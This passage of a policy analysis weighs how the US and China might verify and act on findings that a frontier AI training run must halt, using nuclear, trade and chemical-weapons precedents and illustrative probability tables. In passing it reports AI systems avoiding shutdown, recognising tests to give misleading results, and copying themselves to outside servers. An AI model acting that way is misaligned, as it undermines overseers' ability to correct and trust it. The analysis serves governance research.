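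But the most worrying behaviour may be one the protocol doesn't cover because nobody thought to test for it, and the experts would then be arguing about judgement again.

If they still disagreed, ABACC would offer only part of a solution, because its commission could split two against two. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects the same plants, and its agreement with the two countries requires it to reach independent conclusions. It could therefore still reach a finding if Argentine and Brazilian officials colluded or deadlocked. No international body currently provides this second check for AI.

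### What Chinese scientists have already signed

Joint authorship has gone further in describing the risks of AI than in testing particular models. The older example is the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. About thirty governments named members to an advisory panel for its first full edition, in January 2025. China's nominee was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has since become one of CnAISDA's leading figures. The panel advised Bengio on the content and did not endorse any policy.

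The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave Chinese scientists a larger role, since its members wrote the report themselves. The UN General Assembly chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, for terms that began in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing (Li Menghan, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). Wang founded Alibaba Cloud (Fudan University, 2026), so he has experience inside a leading AI company.

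They put their names to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. The panel's members write that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. They also think the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage may lead to catastrophe. Two years earlier in Geneva, the Chinese delegates had dismissed this kind of worry as academic.

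But the comparison is loose. The panel's members serve in their personal capacities, so Beijing can ignore what Song and Wang wrote without contradicting itself. The report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, so Song and Wang may not agree with the passages on control. The panel also avoids prescribing policy, so it does not identify any model in the report as too dangerous or ask anyone to stop. The same is true of the International AI Safety Report. Joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet, go further towards action but do not bind governments either.

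Chinese scientists will sign a frank account of the dangers of AI when doing so hurts no Chinese company. This is useful evidence that they and their Western colleagues can agree on the science, but much weaker evidence about whether they would sign a finding against Alibaba.

### Whether a seat becomes a veto

The main objection is that Beijing could use its seat to stop a halt determination from appearing. Its experts could ask for more trials, query the software or dispute the wording, and the government could say that the scientists were still working without ever rejecting a finding. That might be worse than a refusal, which would at least make China's position clear. A delay could be enough to defeat the halt if a breakthrough left human-level AI only a few months of training away. The UN panel's 40 scientists published their preliminary report five months after their terms began, even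 though no company's interests were at stake. Their report was a broad survey, so a test of one model should go faster.

Marzo's talk comes closest to answering this from experience. During one inspection, ABACC's inspectors found an anomaly, and the operator refused to give them the information they needed, so they reported that they could draw no conclusion about the site. ABACC's head sent a fax to the four commissioners. The commissioner from the inspected country's foreign ministry told his minister, who told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to cooperate, and ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose board might not meet for three months and where an anomaly could take years to resolve.

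Here a seat sped things up because the person who learned of the problem already worked for the government that had to fix it. A Chinese official on a joint board could do the same with a stubborn company in Shenzhen. But this is one case, from an officer who was proud of his agency, and the obstruction came from an operator rather than a president. Marzo said he had never felt pressure from either government, but didn't know what would happen if relations between Brazil and Argentina went bad. Relations between the United States and China are already bad, so his example can't answer the objection where it is strongest.

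Diluted findings seem a smaller danger than delay. The UN panel had members from China, Russia, Iran and the United States, and its warnings about control are still clear. Its members could record disagreements instead of hiding them in vague wording, and a joint assessment could allow the same.

The effect of delay depends on what happens to the training run while the experts argue. The treaty proposal is unclear about this, because it leaves the burden of proof unsettled. These are three possible rules, assuming that each government can tell its own experts not to sign:

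| While the two sides disagree | The company's own government could | The rival government could |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues until both sign that the model is too dangerous | Protect the company indefinitely | Do nothing to stop it |
| Training stops until both sign that the model is safe | Do nothing to restart it | Keep the company idle indefinitely |
| Training pauses for 30 days, then an outside panel decides | Argue its case and perhaps lose | Cost the company 30 days, or more if the panel agrees |

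The objection succeeds under the first rule, because China's seat would let it veto any halt in Shenzhen, just as Washington could veto one in California. The second rule removes the incentive to protect a company by delaying, but it lets each government freeze the other's best laboratory, so neither is likely to agree to it. The third rule limits the damage from both kinds of abuse and is probably the best.

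Letting an outside panel overrule the Chinese experts also brings back the problem that the seat was supposed to solve. Beijing may again have to shut down a Chinese company on the word of foreigners, though this time after its own experts have chosen the tests, seen the evidence and argued the case. The inclusion view depends on Beijing caring a good deal about that difference, and WAICO's voting rules are only weak evidence that it does.

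An assessment could be useful even if the experts could not agree on a conclusion, provided they had already signed the record of results. Both governments would then have the same account of what the model did, endorsed by their own scientists. If the model had copied itself to an outside server in 40 of 100 trials, Beijing might take that seriously even without a joint conclusion.

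## The view that each side should make its own finding and recognise the other's

Beijing could learn of a danger from its own scientists without putting them on a panel with foreigners. A Chinese institute could test the Shenzhen model by itself, using methods both sides had accepted beforehand, and reach its own finding. An American institute would do the same for the model in California, and each side would then recognise the other's results.

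Beijing would be stopping a Chinese company because of a Chinese institute's finding, so nobody could say it was taking orders from London or Washington. Neither government would have to let the other's experts into its best laboratories, and there would be no evenly split board that could deadlock. But each institute might go easy on its own country's companies.

### Why the institutes would divide the work

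Scholefield and colleagues expect mutual recognition for a reason taken from *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, a summary of a small expert workshop by Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024). Some tests require extensive access to a model and evaluators with security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models that companies develop in its own jurisdiction.

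Institutes outside China can examine some finished Chinese models themselves, because several leading companies there publish their models' weights. But a halt is meant to come during training, when only the company and perhaps its own government can examine the model.

Even friendly institutions might keep their most sensitive tests apart. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the work of UK AISI and the EU's AI Office into four levels, from full collaboration down to separation. It places recognising each other's evaluation results under collaboration, but evaluations that need sensitive information or access to the model under separation. If the two institutions followed both suggestions, each would sometimes accept conclusions from tests it had not seen. That takes a lot of trust, and Britain and the EU are on far better terms than the United States and China.

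Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that the two institutions could work out compatible methods for setting risk thresholds, while each adjusts the thresholds to its own priorities and risk tolerance. That would be a major problem for a halt, because two institutes could agree that a model copied itself to an outside server in 3 of 100 trials, and one of them could still consider that acceptable.

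When the paper was written, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations, so recognition would have gone only one way. The same could happen with China if its institute had little to offer in return.

### A Chinese-led proposal

The best evidence that Chinese experts would consider such an arrangement is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which came out in November. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual conference the Chinese government started in 2014.

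Zeng Yi, the CnAISDA figure who advised on the International AI Safety Report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-lead the programme behind the document. Zeng is one of the writing group's eleven members, but Ó hÉigeartaigh is not. All eleven work for Chinese universities and institutes or for the conference itself. A much longer list of experts and contributors includes people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the AI company MiniMax and CAICT, and a few from Western organisations such as the British Standards Institution. Some contributors may only have sent comments, so being listed doesn't mean they support the recommendations.

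According to a note near the beginning, the conclusions are the writing group's scholarly interpretations and "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country". Beijing can therefore ignore them, just as it can ignore what Song and Wang wrote for the UN panel. Still, Zeng would probably not have used this organisation to publish a proposal that Chinese officials found offensive.

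Zeng and his co-authors note that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or use different benchmarks and red-team tasks. They therefore want countries to begin by exchanging methods and carrying out joint evaluations, and then to "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They give no dates, and their wording does not commit any country to recognising another's results.

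They are more specific about the early stages. Evaluators would agree on how to classify risks, what conditions to test under and how to present results. They would build benchmarks and datasets together and jointly red-team models under controlled conditions. In their results, they would distinguish a model's capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The proposal also includes international cooperation to gather evidence on extreme scenarios, including loss of control over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

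This proposal is close to what a halt would need, but it has gaps. For risks with severe consequences, it calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. A halt would have to come earlier, during training. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover. It defines frontier AI by capability and, unlike the treaty, sets no compute threshold. That last gap looks possible to close, since *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) reports that legal scholars and industry figures in China have proposed registering or licensing models by capability or compute.

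The paper also assesses how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The group included China, the United States and most of the network's other members. Fourteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, making standards compatible and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for a category that combines mutual recognition of certification, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. That category is too broad to show how many countries recognise each other's AI tests, but the results suggest that countries have made more progress on the early stages of this sequence than on the last.

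### How mutual recognition works

Mutual recognition is routine in trade. Suppose a factory in Guangdong wants to sell kettles in Germany. Both countries take part in the IECEE, an international system for recognising safety tests of electrical products, and the China Quality Certification Centre issues certificates under it. The process has five steps:

1. The members agree on a common protocol. For kettles this is an international standard that sets out the tests and what counts as passing.
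2. An accreditation body checks that the Chinese laboratory has the staff, equipment and procedures to run those tests.
3. Experts from other members' organisations inspect the laboratory and the Chinese certification body, and return every few years. This is called peer assessment.
4. The members treat each other's results as equivalent. A German certification body can grant its own safety mark on the strength of the Chinese report, testing only for national differences such as the plug.
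5. Members keep a right to suspend. The German body can challenge a report it doubts, and the scheme can suspend a laboratory that does bad work.

For this to work, the Germans have to trust the laboratory, which they can check through peer assessment, but they don't have to like or trust the Chinese government.

Governments have a similar arrangement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, for security evaluations of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Its roughly thirty members include the United States, Germany, Japan and India. China was not a member as of 2025, although it has adopted the same criteria as a national standard. Its absence may be due to the other members' reluctance as much as its own.

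The members of this arrangement are on friendly terms, but their trust in each other is limited. Since 2014 they have generally recognised each other's evaluations only at the lower levels of rigour, unless they have jointly written the detailed requirements for that type of product. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate where national security is at stake.

China takes part in mutual recognition for kettles but not for firewalls, and a dangerous AI model is more like a firewall. Both are security matters, and evaluating either one reveals things the developer would rather keep secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that extensive joint testing may require privileged access to the models and the evaluation systems, and could compromise both. Peer assessment would raise the same problem, since a Chinese expert who watched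 the Americans test a model for cyberattack skills might learn a good deal about cyberattacks.

Common protocols would also be harder to write for AI models than for kettles. Both countries consider testing important, but *Promising Topics* reports that Chinese evaluations focus more on controlling politically sensitive content and less on abilities that matter for national security. If China certified that a model avoids forbidden subjects, Washington still would not know whether the model can escape from its servers. The differences may have narrowed since 2025, and Zeng and his co-authors clearly want to test for more than politics.

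Agreeing on how much danger is too much would be harder still. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that might write standards. It suggests leaving safety thresholds for frontier models to the signatories of the Seoul declaration, because thresholds reflect the risk appetite and values of like-minded countries. For a group that includes China, it suggests procedural standards that would build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. China would then have no part in writing the standard on which a halt depends.

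Companies' incentives also differ between product testing and a halt. The kettle factory wants its product tested, because passing once lets it sell in many countries. Recognition saves money for exporters in every member country, so they press their governments to keep it going. In a halt, the result that matters is a failure, and the company that fails loses its most valuable project, so no exporter would lobby for recognition of that result. Companies might accept mutual recognition more readily if it also covered passes, so that a model that passed in one country could be sold in the other without repeating every test.

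### What a distrusted alarm is worth

Suspicion weakens a finding but does not make it worthless. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance the Shenzhen model is dangerous, and an institute from the network tests it and flags it as dangerous. The official believes an honest institute would flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

If 100 of 1,000 models like this one were dangerous, an honest institute would raise the alarm about 80 of them and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of those 170 alarms, 80 would be right, so hearing one should raise the official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 47%.

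Now suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the institute would raise the alarm whatever its tests showed, perhaps to slow down a Chinese company. The official would then expect such alarms about 300 of the 1,000 models, 30 dangerous and 270 safe. The institute would test the other 700 honestly and raise the alarm about 56 dangerous models and 63 safe ones. Only 86 of the 419 alarms would be about dangerous models, so an alarm would raise the official's belief that a model is dangerous only to about 21%.

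Then a Chinese institute, which the official trusts, tests the model independently with the same error rates. Of the 419 models, it would flag roughly 69 of the dangerous ones and 33 of the safe ones. If it confirms the finding, the official should be about 67% sure that the model is dangerous. The Chinese test alone would have made the official only 47% sure, so the foreign alarm added 20 percentage points even though the official distrusts it. If the Chinese institute finds nothing, the official's belief that the model is dangerous falls to about 5%, lower than before anyone tested.

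The effect of other levels of suspicion looks like this:

| Chance that the foreign institute would raise the alarm regardless | Belief after the foreign alarm | Belief after a Chinese institute confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 88% |
| 30% | 21% | 67% |
| 60% | 14% | 56% |
| 100% | 10% | 47% |

Even if the official trusted the foreign institute completely, they would put the chance of danger at only 47%. A government that wanted proof of danger before stopping a company could reasonably refuse to act on a single alarm from its closest ally, so confirmation matters most if the burden of proof lies with the institutes. If the government wanted proof of safety instead, it would find a 21% chance of danger far too high. Under the Observatory's 2024 outline, which put the burden of proof on laboratories, the company would have had to stop before the alarm, when the official put the danger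 at 10%.

Suspicion also makes an all-clear less convincing. Washington may wonder whether a Chinese institute would clear the Shenzhen model even if it were dangerous. If an American official puts the chance of that at 30%, an all-clear lowers the official's estimate of the risk that the model is dangerous from 10% to 5%. It would fall to about 2% if the official trusted the institute to report honestly. Doubt about all-clears may be the bigger problem for mutual recognition, since an institute can protect its own country's company by saying nothing.

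### When both institutes make the same mistake

The 67% depends on the two institutes making their mistakes independently. Suppose they use identical tests and so make the same mistakes. When the Chinese institute confirms the alarm, the official learns that the foreigners were honest but gets no further evidence about the model, so the official's belief rises only to 47%.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous when they lead both institutes to miss a dangerous model. This could happen if a model recognised the tests and behaved well until they were over. If the institutes' mistakes are independent, both will miss 4 of every 100 dangerous models, compared with 20 if they share a blind spot. An official who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was dangerous would lower that to about 0.5% after two honest all-clears, assuming independent mistakes. With a shared blind spot, the right figure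 is 2.4%, but an official who didn't know about the blind spot would have no reason to use it.

Mutual recognition requires common tests so that the institutes can compare their results, but the more tests they share, the more likely they are to miss the same things. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* mentions the further difficulty that a model can score well on a test because its training data overlapped with the questions. Unlike products such as kettles, AI models can learn from their safety tests, so a published protocol would become less useful over time.

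A sensible compromise might be for the institutes to share a core of tests and each add others that it keeps secret. Their results would be somewhat less comparable, but the institutes would be more likely to catch each other's mistakes. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest something similar for Britain and the EU, whose institutions could both interpret the same evaluations where the methods are uncertain.

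### Three rules for acting on a foreign finding

Mutual recognition leaves open what a government must do when it receives a foreign finding. A treaty could make one institute's finding binding on both sides, require findings from both institutes, or require the side receiving a finding to run its own tests by a deadline and halt if they confirm the danger.

The table gives a rough comparison using the same invented error rates. It assumes that the institutes make independent mistakes and that both can test the model well enough, which would take more access than either government has offered. The last column shows the outcome if one institute raises the alarm 30% of the time regardless of its test results.

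| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Safe models halted if one institute is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding binds both sides | 96% | 19% | 43% |
| Both must find, but neither has to test | 64% at most | 1% at most | 4% at most |
| A foreign finding obliges the other side to test | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| The same, with a third test if they disagree | 90% | 3% | 8% |

A rule that let either side's finding bind both would catch nearly every dangerous model. But an institute that wanted to hurt its rival could use the rule to stop many safe ones, so Beijing and Washington would both have good reason to refuse it.

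Requiring both institutes to make a finding solves that problem but lets either one block a halt by not investigating. If the network raised the alarm about the Shenzhen model, the Chinese institute could decline to look at it, and there would be no halt. China wouldn't even have to dispute the evidence. This rule achieves the 64% if both institutes always do their work.

The duty to test closes that loophole. It requires very little acceptance at first, because Beijing only has to treat the foreign finding as evidence worth checking. China's own institute then decides whether the finding is valid. If the institute confirms it, the treaty requires a halt, which would be based on a Chinese finding prompted by a foreign one.

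The duty also fits the limits on access. Foreign evaluators might notice something worrying through a model's public interface or in an earlier released version. The Chinese institute could then examine the new model in depth, which the foreign evaluators could not do. In the California case, the Chinese institute could test similar Chinese models instead. Those tests would matter most under the wider halt in the Observatory's 2024 outline.

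The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has ratified, offers a precedent for answering on notice. A state asked to clear up doubts about its compliance must reply within ten days. Scholefield and colleagues point to a stronger power in the same treaty, the challenge inspection, which international inspectors can carry out when one member suspects another of cheating. No state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. The power may have deterred cheating, or governments may have found it too provocative to use. A duty to test is milder because the suspected country does its own testing.

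Zeng and his co-authors propose something similar for AI incidents that have already happened, with specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalating a problem, and deadlines for responding. Extending this to worrying test results would be a modest change to the proposal, but a large political step if a result could stop a training run.

The duty to test would need a rule for what happens when a side misses the deadline. Suppose China has 30 days to test the Shenzhen model and does not respond. If nothing happens, the deadline has no force. If the foreign finding then takes effect automatically, China has a strong reason to test on time, but it has also agreed that foreigners can sometimes stop its companies. Beijing might accept this more readily than a finding that binds from the start, because it could always prevent the automatic effect by doing the test.

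A deadline can't make an institute test honestly. If the Chinese institute had a 30% chance of clearing the model whatever it found, the share of dangerous models halted would fall from 64% to about 45%. A third test by an outside panel would help, but it would let outsiders overrule the Chinese institute.

Either side could also abuse the rule by sending a stream of notices to tie up the other's evaluators and, if training had to pause during each test, its companies. The treaty could limit the number of notices each year, or require the sender to describe the behaviour it saw and the test that produced it. Honest notices would need that description too, because if the network told Beijing only that the Shenzhen model was dangerous, the Chinese institute might test it for the wrong thing and truthfully report that it had found nothing.

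## The view that neither side will be bound by the other's findings

Proposals for a seat for China, a mixed panel and a duty to test all assume that a government will stop a valuable project when an agreed procedure produces a result that requires a halt. Sceptics doubt that China or the United States would. They expect each government to decide based on what it would lose by stopping, regardless of who signed the determination.

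This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose Chinese and American experts agree that the hypothetical California model is dangerous. The company might then tell the US president that it can fix the fault in a month, his generals might tell him that the model is their best defence against hackers, and his economic advisers might warn that a halt would crash the stock market. He could believe the experts and still let training continue, and no court or police force could make him stop it.

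The United States has refused to be bound by an international ruling before. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had broken international law by backing rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### How each side sees the race

Aalok Mehta directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to speed up to win. The two governments held formal talks four months later, so his account is partly out of date. But a government can talk about AI without agreeing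 to limit it, and the race still shapes American policy.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China's position also makes cooperation harder. According to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, he told a panel that the United States has an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A country with no hope of winning would give up less by stopping. McGuire suggested that the limited results of the two leaders' September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is also doubtful, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

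In China, the doubts are more about American motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. On 16 November, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, Washington did so by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave that warning in December. Guo was talking about chips rather than halts, but an official who expects new restrictions whatever China agrees to has little reason to halt a training run to gain goodwill.

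Both governments have already treated one warning about AI as a trick. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in frontier AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. The rhetoric has since cooled, but a call for a halt could easily revive it.

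### How high the price of stopping is

A simple rule sums up most of the sceptics' argument. A government that follows its interests will halt when the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm halting would prevent, is greater than what the government would lose by halting. Suppose an official rates the harm from losing control of AI at 100. The table uses invented figures for the losses from halting to show how sure of the danger the official would have to be. If the rival keeps training, halting alone prevents only half the harm in this example, because the rival may still lose control of its own model.

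| How the official sees a halt | Cost of halting | Halts above this chance of danger if the rival halts too | Halts above this chance if the rival trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial setback | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| A lasting loss of ground | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Defeat in a winner-takes-all race | 80 | 80% | Never |

In the earlier example, the official who half distrusted the foreign institute put the danger at 21% after its alarm and 67% after a Chinese institute confirmed it. If that official saw a halt as a commercial setback, they would halt on the foreign alarm alone. An official who feared a lasting loss of ground would wait for the confirmation and then halt. But one who feared defeat in a winner-takes-all race would keep training even at 67%. Joint staffing would change that only if it made the finding much more convincing. The sceptics in effect believe the leaders of both countries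 think like this last official.

The sceptics' argument has a weak point, though. An official who counts a halt as a loss of 80 must think that losing the race would be nearly as bad as everyone losing control of AI. But if the race ends in a system that nobody controls, no country wins. A selfish government that believed this would halt to save itself. So the sceptics' prediction depends less on governments being selfish than on their leaders doubting the danger, and leaders can change their minds.

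A treaty could be useful even to a government that halts only when it wants to, because it could change what the government wants. Suppose an official who fears a lasting loss of ground has only the Chinese institute's finding to go on, and so puts the danger at 47%. That official would halt if sure that the Americans would too, but not otherwise. A treaty that made the American halt credible would change the official's decision without asking anyone to act against their interests.

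Great powers sometimes give way to outsiders' findings when they have little to lose. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization ruled against American tariffs on steel, and the European Union threatened to retaliate. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month, but he said they had achieved their purpose and did not admit that he was complying with the ruling. Steel tariffs were worth far less to the United States, though, than its lead in AI is now.

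### Why each side would keep the other's testers out

Western officials would also have a security reason to exclude Chinese testers, even honest ones. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators have to make the model do it, so they remove or bypass its safeguards, try different prompts and tools until something works, and write down what worked.

Suppose a mixed team tests whether the California model can break into a bank's computers, and it succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts. The logs would record which weaknesses it found, which prompts led it there, and which of the company's safeguards failed. A Chinese tester who remembered even a small part of this would go home knowing something useful about attacking banks. The 38 failures would also show a competitor where the model gets stuck.

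American officials already think that China exploits the access it has. The White House has accused Chinese actors of copying American models from their outputs and deliberately stripping out the safety protections, according to the Los Angeles Times. An official who believes this might expect shared testing to give China more capable models with fewer safeguards. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

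The objection is weaker for some of the tests that matter most to the treaty. Learning that a model resisted shutdown in 9 of 100 trials would give a tester embarrassing information about the company, but hardly a weapon. But an AI system that was hard to shut down would probably also be good at hacking and at copying itself, and a spy would want to know how it did both. Technical safeguards might let testers reach a conclusion without seeing as much of the system.

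Chinese officials have their own reasons to fear inspection. A foreign expert in a Shenzhen data centre would see which chips it used. Gulf News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. If an inspector found smuggled chips, Washington would have evidence to justify new restrictions, and if the chips were Chinese, it would learn how good they were. Bessent says only that he thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

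Beijing also has dangerous models of its own to protect. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. Anyone in Beijing who opposed inspections could point to Iraq, where US intelligence used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, according to American newspaper reports in 1999.

### Whether Washington would halt on a Chinese finding

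The question of whether China would accept a finding from the network also applies in reverse. Suppose CnAISDA announces that its scientists, using a California company's public interface, got a model to copy itself to an outside server. It then issues a halt determination on the next version, which the company is still training. Would Washington stop the company?

American officials would first ask who was behind the finding, and several of the institutions in CnAISDA depend on the Chinese state. Since the model was ahead of anything in China, the officials would also suspect CnAISDA of wanting to slow a competitor, much as Beijing would suspect the network.

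Current US policy suggests that Washington would refuse to be bound by a foreign institute's findings. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He would probably count a halt called by a foreign institute as globalist regulation. He has also made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China. Elbridge Colby, who heads policy at the Pentagon, said in December that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Colby was not discussing AI, but a halt that let a Chinese company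 catch up would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

The US government has been wary even of British testers, and for a time asked American companies not to share unreleased models with UK AISI. It is very unlikely to recognise a Chinese finding as valid, let alone halt because of it, but it might still treat the finding as evidence. If CnAISDA published its method, American evaluators would probably try to reproduce the result, and if they succeeded, the government would have an American finding to act on.

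The policy could change. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and some Democrats want much tougher rules. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But she is one member, and she was asking for an American decision. A Chinese finding might make a pause harder to enact, because the company could accuse its critics in Congress of doing Beijing's work.

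The refusal matters for the treaty's design as well as its prospects. If the United States, the network's most powerful member, would not stop a company because CnAISDA said so, Beijing can fairly ask why a treaty should require China to stop one because the network said so.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The best evidence against the sceptics is that Washington and Beijing have started to cooperate on AI safety. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led it. At the end of Xi's later visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

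The two governments published nearly identical accounts. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council described the same exchange of views and the same channel, but called the technology AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Berkowitz reported that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", which the State Council's wording slightly contradicts.

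The close match is encouraging because the two governments have previously used the same words to mean different things. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts of the Beijing summit in May and found that both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it. But the September accounts may match partly because the governments agreed on so little. Neither passage mentions testing models, setting thresholds or stopping training. Two days later, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

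The exchange of testing practices that Bessent forecast in November would go a little further. But a government can exchange practices by explaining how it tests models, without revealing any results. Bessent was also talking about tests before release, not during training.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave the date as 27 November. Writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) described the meeting as upcoming and argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

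Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

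Sceptics can fairly describe all this as two governments agreeing only to things that require no sacrifice. Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks puts AI in front of officials with real power, but those officials are also bargaining over tariffs and chips, so they might be tempted to trade a safety finding for something else.

### How far a warning falls short of a finding

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a channel for prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's models. A government using it would disclose incidents involving its own country's AI, whereas a halt determination would come from outsiders and require the government to act.

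Suppose the Shenzhen model breaks into a hospital's computers in Ohio. Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that this was an accident, not an attack. Washington would have to decide whether to believe it, and Beijing could still let the company keep training. Suppose instead that the model only copies itself from one machine to another inside the company's test system. Beijing might not have to report this because it harms nobody outside, even though it would be a much better time to stop training.

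Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. He said the channel would probably also need technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions. He thought its survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A treaty with a halt would have the same requirements, so the channel could be a useful start. But by mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

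The steps from a warning to a halt look like this:

| What a government would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warn the other about an incident involving its own country's model | Both have agreed to set up a channel, but Bessent gave no start date |
| Explain how it tests models before release | Bessent expects this, but neither September text mentions it |
| Treat the other's finding as evidence | No agreement |
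| Recognise the other's finding as valid | No agreement |
| Halt because of the other's finding | No agreement, and Trump opposes foreign control of AI |

The channel might still make the later steps easier. McGuire thinks that dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Suppose that, after several honest warnings, the Chinese official put the chance of the foreign institute deliberately raising a false alarm at 10% instead of 30%. The institute's next alarm would then raise the official's estimate of the danger to about 32% instead of 21%. If the official feared a lasting loss of ground, that would be just enough to halt, provided the Americans halted too.

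This is probably too hopeful, because a government that admits its own accidents may still lie about a rival's model. The rival has good reason to believe an admission, since it hurts the government making it, but that government loses very little by making accusations about the rival's best model.

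## How China has treated safety findings made by outsiders

The closest precedent for a halt call so far is a series of tests that American and British institutes have run on Chinese models since 2025. Beijing's reaction to them is relevant because members of the network made the findings without China, although none of the tests dealt with loss of control or came with a demand to stop training.

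### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies.

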